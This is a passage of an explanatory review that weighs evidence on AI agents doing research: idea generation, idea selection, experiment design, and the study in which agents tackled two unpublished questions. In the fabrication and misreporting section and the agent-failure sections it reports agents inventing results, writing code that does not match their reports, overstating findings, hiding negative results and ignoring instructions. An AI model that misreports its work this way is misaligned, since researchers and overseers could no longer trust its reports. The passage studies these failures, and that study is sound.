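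Invented results, however, have become much rarer in the best systems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 39 computer science papers each and compared every paper with the files behind it. The reported results or methods did not match the files in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5.

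*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents 100 research tasks each, from seven scientific fields. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. These studies define fabrication differently, so the figures don't form a single trend, but 3 in 100 is much lower than 8 in 10.

Other kinds of misreporting remain common in every system Fei and colleagues tested. In 72% of the 800 runs, the code did not do what the report described. In 78%, the agent overstated its findings and hid negative results. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 8% of the failures the judge found.

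It is often unclear which stage caused such a failure. If a paper describes five repeat runs but the code performed only one, either the implementation departed from the plan or the writing misreported the implementation. Fei and colleagues count a mismatch between code and method as an implementation failure, and a claim with no run behind it as a writing failure. A different rule could make either stage look worse on the same 800 runs.

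### What researchers chose to hand over

The Agents4Science conference, held in October 2025, provides evidence of how researchers divide the work with AI in practice. It required an AI system to be the lead author of every paper, with people as optional co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Authors graded the division of labour from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI) at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiment, analysing the data, and writing.

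Authors reported more human involvement in hypotheses and experiments, and more AI autonomy in analysis and writing. This is roughly the order AutoHRS would suggest, and the opposite of automating ideas first. Even so, the most common pattern was fully AI-driven research, Bianchi and colleagues' term for a D at all four stages. It accounted for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers.

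Bianchi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. The evidence is weak because 14.9% is only about seven papers. If fully AI-driven submissions had succeeded as often as the rest, about eleven would have been accepted, and a shortfall of four could easily be chance. A broader group of papers, in which AI did most of the work at every stage, made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%).

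The grades are also a poor measure of ability because they record what authors chose to delegate. People may keep the hypothesis for themselves because they enjoy that work or are accountable for it. The conference accepted only AI-led research, which gave authors a reason to choose projects that suited AI and to report a large AI share. Percentages are also hard to interpret for hypotheses, since a researcher who rejects nineteen AI suggestions and keeps the twentieth could fairly claim either most of the credit or almost none.

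The stages that authors most often left to AI were not always the ones it did well. Writing was among the most delegated, yet an automated check found at least one suspect reference in about 56% of the submissions. Authors delegated ideas less often, but according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), one of the ideas that ChatGPT gave Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, led to one of the conference's three top papers. However, Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed submissions, found the papers she read technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

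The Agents4Science conference collected some better evidence of ability. Its *Paper Submissions* page shows automated code audits next to the authors' grades for AI involvement, so researchers could check whether papers that relied more on AI also had more faulty code.

### Why the rankings disagree

Suppose an agent working on the training-schedule problem proposes to drop the schedule and have a second, smaller model choose the size of every step. Reviewers might find this more novel than the human idea, as reviewers did with the AI ideas in the 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. AutoHRS would give it close to zero for method, because the human paper kept a schedule. Both scores could be right whether or not the idea works. If the agent then tests the idea on one collection of images but reports results for three, its paper is untruthful, however good the idea was.

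These measures also favour different stages. Ratings of novelty and promise favour ideas, because a proposal can look excellent before there is any evidence against it. Resemblance favours stages with fewer acceptable answers, such as writing up known results or coding a known method. Checks for truthfulness find most failures in implementation and writing, because a proposal has no results to misreport. An agent with the same ability at every stage could therefore look strongest at ideas in one study and weakest at them in another.

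Better grading can reduce the problem but not remove it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for research agents depend on answers people have already worked out. Without such answers, graders have to judge the output itself, and a paper can seem sound even if its experiments were never run as described.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave a typical human submission to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, the average for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85. Some of that drop may come from the change of reviewers, but the manuscripts had looked better than the work behind them.

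Experts who have worked on the same question grade more harshly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers who wrote two human papers gave agents' attempts at the same questions 2 and 1 out of 6. These grades are for whole papers, so they can't be used to rank the stages of research.

Of all these measures, only the quality ratings support the forecast that AI will master ideas first, and they also distinguish least between ideas. The ratings are predictions about experiments that nobody has run, so checking them requires running the experiments.

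## Do AI-generated ideas hold up when they are carried out?

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) made the most direct check on reviewers' ratings in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They had researchers turn 43 ideas from the 2024 comparison into finished projects and asked new reviewers to score the results. The AI ideas lost much more of their rating than the human ideas did. The ideation-execution gap is this fall in rating between the written proposal and the finished project.

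### Carrying out 43 ideas

Each of the 43 researchers named their preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a paper of at least four pages. On average they spent 103 hours on the project.

They could change details of the experiments, such as a dataset or a baseline, but not the proposed method. The experimenters checked every change, and human ideas needed an average of 2.9 changes, compared with 3.1 for AI ideas. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews.

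These reviewers thought that the researchers had followed both kinds of idea equally faithfully (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas, 6.42 for AI ideas) and written equally good code. The researchers did spend fewer hours on the AI ideas, 94 against 113, though they also knew those topics slightly better. Careless work on the AI ideas is therefore an unlikely explanation for the scores, which are averages on a scale from 1 to 10:

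| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept their scores on every measure except the overall rating, which fell by 0.63 points. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 to 1.98 points on all four measures. If the scores of human and AI ideas were equally prone to fall, differences this large would occur by chance at most 2.5% of the time on any one measure. The test can detect the difference with only 43 projects because it compares each idea with its own earlier score, which removes the large differences between strong and weak ideas.

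The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead over the human ones, but it is less clear that they ended up worse. Although the AI ideas scored lower on all four measures, none of the differences was statistically significant when Si, Hashimoto and Yang treated each idea as one observation. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. The first analysis is safer because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

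### What reviewers missed in the proposals

Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote about an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, almost all the reviewers considered the measured performance, and their scores often depended heavily on it. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", received a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

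Reviewers of the finished projects also criticized unsuitable metrics, missing baselines, high computing costs and methods that would not carry over to other problems. Some of these faults were already in the proposals, but the first reviewers seldom commented on such details. Having people review proposals is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because they can miss faults that a careful reading would reveal.

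Six of the AI ideas included plans for people to judge the AI's output, which had helped them in the first reviews. The researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead, to save time and money. The plan for "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts, which one of the first reviewers had called a possible major contribution. A later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no human evaluation. None of the human ideas needed this change. The gap remains significant without these six ideas, so they explain only a small part of it.

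The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a disappointing result doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps the first reviewers overrated the ideas' novelty. Poor results may also have lowered the later reviewers' opinion of everything, since their overall scores correlated strongly with all their other scores.

### How much 43 projects can show

Part of the gap may be due to chance in which ideas were selected. In the full 2024 comparison, AI ideas scored about 0.4 points higher than human ideas on expected effectiveness, but among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. The random draw evidently picked AI ideas with unusually generous first reviews, and such ideas tend to score lower when reviewed again, whether a person or an AI wrote them. This could account for only about half a point of the 1.88-point fall in effectiveness.

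All of the ideas were also about prompting, so the result may not extend to research that needs new data, large training runs or a laboratory. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model's proposals might hold up better when tested, or they might only be more persuasive.

The scores of individual AI and human ideas also overlapped a lot, which the averages don't show. Si, Hashimoto and Yang published eight randomly chosen projects in full. After execution, the five AI ideas among them scored from 2.3 to 5.0 overall, and the three human ideas scored from 3.0 to 5.3. Several of the 43 researchers later developed their projects into paper submissions.

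Scores given before the ideas were carried out poorly predicted the scores given afterward, which may be the most troubling result for the argument that ideas should be automated first. The correlation was weak for most measures and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less than the others once finished. A laboratory that had used those ratings to choose which AI ideas to test would have gained little from them.

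### Would scientists pursue the ideas of newer models?

Three large studies from 2026 cover more models and more fields, but none of them carries out the ideas. The survey by Bao and colleagues comes closest to testing whether AI ideas are useful to working scientists. They gave 26 language models the background and the unsolved puzzle from each scientist's preprint, withheld the scientist's hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Each scientist saw five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to pursue it.

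Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. Perceived probability mattered about two and a half times as much as novelty, which was the reason AI ideas had led in 2024. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing than their colleagues to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility or probability.

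The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which says that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but each of the 26 models did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. This gap matters because finding that a plausible treatment has no effect can save other laboratories years of work.

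The survey is large, but it doesn't show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate human hypotheses alongside them. They had already found the puzzle, so the models only had to suggest answers. A hypothesis that a scientist is willing to pursue may also turn out to be false.

### The narrow range of AI ideas

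Ideas can each be reasonable but too similar to one another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this using 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea. Another model then classified every human and AI idea in two ways.

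The human and AI ideas were classified by opportunity pattern and research approach. The opportunity pattern is the reason a study is worth doing, such as a contradiction, a lack of evidence, a high cost or two lines of work that nobody has connected. The research approach is the kind of contribution, such as a theory, a measurement, a tool or a synthesis of existing methods. Connecting separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas.

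In the training-schedule project described earlier, the researcher replaces a gradual reduction in step size with a sharp one. A language model given papers on schedules and papers on averaging several trained models would be more likely to propose a framework that combines the two. Chen, Zhao and Cohan reduced each idea to its main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from the two models they examined and 2.35% of the human ideas, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.92% of the AI ideas and 9.13% of the human ones.

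The AI ideas can still be specific and careful. According to the model that classified the ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly better than the human papers at naming a precise obstacle to overcome, though its ideas also tended towards connection and synthesis.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the same problem in 12 broad fields, from medicine to sociology. They combined five ways of generating ideas, from a single prompt to teams of agents that debate or compete, with five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and every method except the single prompt could search for more. This produced 219,655 valid ideas. Software then placed the ideas and human papers on a map of meaning, where texts about similar things lie close together:

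| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between works in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated citation impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The top row is the fairest comparison, and it shows the smallest gap, about 7.5%. The other rows probably exaggerate the difference, because each AI idea began from all five starting papers, whereas the human papers only had to cite one of them, perhaps in passing. The human papers would therefore tend to be further from the starting papers even if they were no more original. The impact scores are even weaker evidence. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang used the average for the 20 most similar human papers, and this estimate correlates at only 0.155 with a paper's actual citations.

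Most of the models were small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce more varied ones. Its ideas had an average distance of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

Bao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed hypotheses as varied as those of human authors. Yet when Chen, Zhao and Cohan turned on reasoning in two small models, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one and from 52.2% to 59.1% in the other.

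The two results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of variety. Bao and colleagues compared the meanings of several answers to one supplied puzzle, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared how ideas were put together across thousands of papers. For example, ten proposals can cover ten different subjects even if each one combines two existing methods.

### Recombining the papers supplied

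The usual explanation for this narrowness is that a language model treats the papers it is given as parts to combine. The AutoHRS researchers found the same pattern, and the verb counts fit this explanation well. Tang and Yang also found that 90.4% of the AI ideas had a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. This fits the explanation too, because the models mostly kept the questions they were given and changed how to answer them. A comparison with human papers by the same standard would help, because much ordinary research also applies new methods to old questions.

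The tests themselves may encourage recombination, because someone given six abstracts and asked for one idea will naturally look for a link between them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan therefore tried a more neutral prompt. Ideas about connection became slightly less common with one model and slightly more common with another. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers made both models favour connection more. But even the neutral prompt asked for a single idea based only on the supplied papers, so the task may still be part of the cause.

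Letting the models search for other papers had a clearer effect. In the study by Tang and Yang, ideas from the single-prompt method, which could not search, stayed closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.265. The methods with search reached between 0.313 and 0.382, compared with 0.410 for human papers. This suggests that the supplied papers do limit the models, though the methods differed in other ways too. Greater distance was not always an improvement, since the method that moved furthest covered 25.0% of the next year's common topics, while the single prompt covered 33.1%.

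### Larger pools and bolder prompts

Supporters of automating ideas first can reply that the average quality of AI ideas doesn't matter because a laboratory needs only a few good ones. It can generate thousands and select the best, or instruct the model to produce more varied ideas.

Prompts can increase variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two causes of sameness and reports that targeted prompts counteracted both in two experiments on ideas for consumer products. But just asking for originality seems to do little for research ideas. One method Tang and Yang tested told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were more alike than those from the single prompt.

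*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models propose more varied ideas when each run is given a different topic. The study collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science from six models, which could search the literature up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. One of its measures of variety would reach 100 if no proposal shared any part of its idea with similar proposals. Assigning topics raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on this measure from 32 to 74 in machine-learning systems, compared with 85 for human papers.

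The extra variety barely brought the proposals closer to what researchers went on to do. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the content of the 2026 papers' ideas appeared in at least one proposal. Assigning topics raised this share from 0.95% to 1.38% for the same model and area, while the human papers shared 13.56% with one another. Across all models and areas, the proposals averaged only 18% of the human level. The AI proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers, for the same reasons, but seldom proposed the same approach.

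When Zhong and colleagues enlarged two models' pools of proposals by up to 17 times, the overlap with human ideas rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. A similar limit had appeared in the 2024 comparison, where most of the AI ideas were near-duplicates.

Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 ideas from the human papers, without being told which were which, to test whether AI proposals that match no published paper are overlooked opportunities. On a 0 to 100 scale of expected success, they gave the human ideas 71, AI proposals that matched a human paper 54, and those that matched none 47. The unmatched proposals therefore looked like weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

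These ratings are also predictions, and two things favoured the human ideas. The reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which could have influenced their scores. Researchers had also usually tested the human ideas before publishing them, so many that failed would never have become papers, whereas the AI proposals had not been filtered this way.

Selecting from a pool of ideas works in at least one setting where a program can check every idea. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) checked claims written by language models against a table of measured results for every design in a family of small neural networks. A claim might be that one change to a network helps more when another part has a particular setting. When Claude Sonnet wrote 30 claims and then chose ten in a separate step, 83% of the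 chosen claims were true, compared with 79% when it wrote ten directly. With selection, it also found more true claims than other models would have predicted.

That gain came mostly from about ten claims that recurred across runs, and it held for one model on one table, so it may not extend to open-ended research. In the same experiments, when Yang and Shi tuned a system to earn high novelty and quality ratings from an AI judge, the ratings rose but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. A larger pool of ideas helps only if the selection method favours those that are true or useful, and it creates more chances to choose badly if the method favours ideas that sound good.

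### Producing ideas and choosing among them

Several researchers have directly tested how well people or models can pick the better of two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a literature search tool. Groups of five experts also voted on 45 of the pairs.

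*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement of AI safety proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear and confident preference. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on their survey ratings and tested whether it could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher.

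| Judge | What counted as the better idea | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts voting | Measured results | 48.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search, on the same pairs | Measured results | 64.4% |
| AI safety researchers | Other researchers' preference | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, on the same pairs | Researchers' preference | 60% |
| Small trained model, on biology hypotheses | Scientists' novelty ratings | 69% |

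Guessing would be right half the time, so the experts did no better than chance at predicting results, even in their own research areas. The trained model beat them by seven correct answers on only 45 pairs, but it also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance. The trained model was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from the execution study, so some of what it learned carried over to ideas it could not have read about.

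People do much better in *TASTE*, but its correct answers are other people's preferences, and the 77% is only for pairs chosen because researchers felt strongly about them. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Fable 5 was the best model tested, and most of the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model could not search the web, so both might do better under realistic conditions.

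General-purpose AI judges also reject too few ideas. Bao and colleagues found that they rated nearly every hypothesis somewhat above the middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ones harshly. Asking the judges to use extreme scores barely changed this. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. An automated laboratory that relied on such a judge would let most of its weak ideas through.

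The case for automating ideas first therefore still holds for generating candidate ideas. AI can supply reasonable proposals in any quantity, and its ideas were not clearly worse than those of human researchers once carried out. People can offset some of the narrowness of AI's ideas by supplying the questions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, describes a similar remedy in which people identify problems and AI proposes solutions.

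The case for automating the choice among candidate ideas is much weaker. Having a person choose doesn't solve the problem, because experts also struggle to tell from a proposal whether an idea will work. Suppose a laboratory has pairs of ideas, one good and one bad in each, and wants to find ten good ones. If it picks from each pair at random, it needs to carry out about 20 projects. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, it needs about 17. If each project takes thirty training runs, as the training-schedule experiment did, the judge reduces the total from about 600 runs to about 500.

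## Can AI design an experiment that answers the question?

A good idea still needs an experiment that can show whether it works. Before the first run, the researcher has to choose the data, comparisons, measures and controls, and decide how many repeats are needed and what result would count against the idea. A researcher who can change the design after seeing the results can make almost any idea look good.

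### One flawed design and its repair

In 2026, an AI agent designed an experiment on the personas of language models, meaning stable habits such as being formal or cheerful. Developers can give a model such a habit by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen texts), which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The agent had to find out whether each habit corresponds to a particular direction of change in the weights, so that people could measure, combine and control habits.

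David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who had studied the same question with human colleagues, reviewed the agent's paper and found fault with several parts of the design:

| Part of the design | What the agent did | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Picked five by hand | The results did not extend to ten traits | Use an established set, such as the "big five" of personality psychology |
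| Measure | Counted words from a list for each trait | Training on cheerful text and then counting cheerful words can exaggerate the effect | Have independent judges rate the output of every run |
| Control | Compared the changes with random directions | Any fine-tuning might produce a similar pattern | Also fine-tune a model on general instructions |
| Training texts | Used small sets, partly written by the agent | The results might depend on these texts | Repeat with larger and different sets |

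Africa proposed the repairs to the traits and the control, and the other two follow from the criticisms.

The agent did find a good baseline, but only after it had a headline claim. The baseline was steering, a rival technique that alters a model's internal signals while the model runs. Changing the model's weights had no advantage over steering when both had the same training budget, so the agent had to give up the claim.

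One part of the experiment could not have counted against the idea. The agent was testing whether the trained habits would spread to harmful behaviour, but it never managed to produce any harmful behaviour. Africa mainly blamed the training texts for this. A sounder design would first reproduce a known case in which fine-tuning makes a model behave harmfully. If the set-up detected that case, a negative result for other habits would be some evidence that they don't spread to harmful behaviour.

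The number of repeats is easiest to work out for the training-schedule project. Suppose that repeat runs of the same schedule vary in test error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that the researcher cares about any gain of at least 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each schedule needs about

2 × (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 44 runs

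With only five runs of each schedule, the experiment would miss a real gain of this size more than 80% of the time, so a negative result would be almost no evidence against the new schedule.

### Two unpublished questions

The persona experiment comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had submitted both to NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have looked up the answers or learned them in training. The people who had spent months on each question graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this setup a shadow evaluation.

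The other question was about models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels for new rows. Such a model can become inaccurate without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to build an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes in harmless ways. The alarm also had to use something specific to how these models work.

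Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, for six days. Each had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, its own computer and full web access. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no hints about the research.

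Africa gave the persona paper a 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the alarm paper a 1, a strong rejection. Both papers scored higher on originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than on quality (2 and 1). Before the runs, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. The agents handled all of the engineering except one bug in the scaffold, although most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

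The agents started with promising hypotheses that both reviewers noticed were similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses on little evidence. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to try three methods. It saw encouraging results from one, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. It also dropped its most ambitious claim, that trained habits would carry over to untrained behaviour, after an early test found no effect.

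The alarm agent tested six approaches on real tables that it had altered artificially, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried do not work, so the agent was probably right about those signals but wrong to conclude that no others could work.

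The alarm paper recommended a simpler method that doesn't use the model's internal workings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on data that had changed naturally. The agent compared it with the leading alternatives only on the artificial changes. The agent also rebuilt one alternative from scratch although the original code was public, so the comparison may have been unfair.

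### Five recurring failures

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure, according to an essay by two of the researchers, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology).

The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a strong paper needs. Their AI reviewers noticed most of the serious faults, including the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But the reviews mixed these faults with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both agents gave too much weight to one unusually lenient reviewing tool.

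When a review did challenge the basis of an experiment, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than designing a better experiment. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one. Some of the study's co-authors attribute this to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents had become stuck on an early view of the problem.

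Neither agent started over, though each could have handed the question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required a paper and gave no option to report failure. This could have encouraged the alarm agent to turn its failed attempts into a negative finding.

Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so lack of money does not explain the small experiments. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper.

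Finally, the agents forgot instructions as the days went by. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Poor judgement, weak responses to criticism and failure to start again directly affect experiment design. Unspent budgets and forgotten page limits are more like project management failures, and might be easier to fix with better software.

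### A second model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The new agent also ran experiments too small to be conclusive and made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for the final paper. But it found and used a dataset that had changed naturally, which corrected one of the main faults in the earlier design. The study gives no score from Nguyen for this run, so the comparison depends on the team's own assessment.

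The repeat makes a fault in one scaffold a less likely explanation, but scaffolds in general could still be the cause. A reader of the essay objected that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the software around a model than on the model itself. Of the twelve collaborators, three thought a stronger scaffold could have fixed a failure of this kind and eight thought it might have. After some pilot runs, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, with little success.

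Two papers are also a small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2, since their main complaints were about specific, checkable faults that the AI reviewers had often found too. Some of the researchers, including those who wrote the essay, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this, have released the reviews for others to inspect, and want to include researchers who disagree with them in future studies.

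The study is also limited because neither model it tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted that model's abilities in AI research. The study is good evidence about the ways capable agents failed in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how often the best agents fail now.

### Plans on paper

Planning benchmarks cover far more projects, but in less depth. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models the ideas behind 200 papers from ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference, and asked for a research plan for each. It used only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. As in AutoHRS, a language model turned each paper into a checklist, here of what any reasonable plan for the idea should contain.

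One of the ideas concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it has been trained to refuse. The human researchers wanted to know whether the resulting answers are good. According to the checklist, a sound plan would use tasks with known answers, test several jailbreaks on models of different sizes, and include a control to check that training a model to refuse had not damaged its other abilities. GPT-5's plan included a suitable measure of correctness but no analysis of whether jailbreaks reduce correctness more on harder tasks.

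These are the average shares of checklist questions that two OpenAI models satisfied when they had one example plan to follow:

| Section of the plan | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 45% | 63% |
| Key literature | 24% | 44% |
| Methods | 38% | 70% |
| Experimental design | 32% | 57% |
| Resources and ethics | 65% | 81% |
| Overall | 41% | 63% |

GPT-5 was better at describing a method than at designing experiments to test it, but it was far better at design than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier. Its experimental design score rose to 67% when Huang and colleagues took the best of three attempts for each paper, so a laboratory could benefit from generating several plans if it had a reliable way to choose among them.

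The scores are reasonably reliable measures of coverage. The AI grader agreed with human annotators on about 90% of the questions, though it tended to be lenient. But coverage is only part of good design. The persona agent would have earned credit for mentioning its data, measure, control and baseline. A checklist can miss faults in how these parts fit the question, such as the circular measure or the use of five runs where 44 are needed. As with the AutoHRS checklists, a good but unusual design may also lose points.

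Attempts to train models to plan better have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from earlier papers, and its score for experimental design fell from 32% to 28%. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had more success by rewarding a model for good plans instead of having it copy them. The model wrote plans for research goals taken from papers. A fixed copy of the same model, given a checklist drawn from each paper, then graded the plans. It gave credit for a checklist item only if that part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money or effort.

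Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This shows that a model can learn to plan better without running any experiments. But the experts only read the plans, and the execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that readers often miss faults that later become obvious. The human researchers had also set the goals and constraints, so the model did not have to decide what was worth finding out.

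*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested design and implementation on the same projects. It gave agents 461 tasks from 51 published papers, each with a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. The agents had up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

The highest average score was 20.6% for design and 35.0% for implementation. All seven combinations of model and scaffold scored lower for design than for implementation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest implementation score but scored 16.0% for design, where the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest. In the experiments that Kon and colleagues checked by running the code, no combination got everything right more than 0.5% of the time.

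The agents often left out variables that the experiment had to vary or hold constant, or confused the two. Some added irrelevant steps, such as extra settings to tune. These are early-2025 models, so the low scores are out of date. The two scores come from different checklists, so the gap does not prove that design is harder. But the results suggest that a model that can write experimental code can't necessarily decide what the code should test.

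### Predicting the result before running anything

A researcher who could predict results would need to run fewer experiments. In the earlier example of a laboratory looking for ten good ideas, choosing at random took about 600 training runs. Choosing with the version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained, which judged 77% of published pairs correctly, would reduce this to roughly 390.

The model beat the human experts in the same study even though it was scored more strictly. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and earned credit only if it chose the right method both times, whereas the experts judged each pair only once. Under the model's scoring rule, guessing afresh each time would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping the same answer would score 50%.

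Its result on unpublished ideas is less secure. The 63.6% reported earlier comes from 21 correct answers on 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with its baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, a predictor could do well by favouring the baseline.

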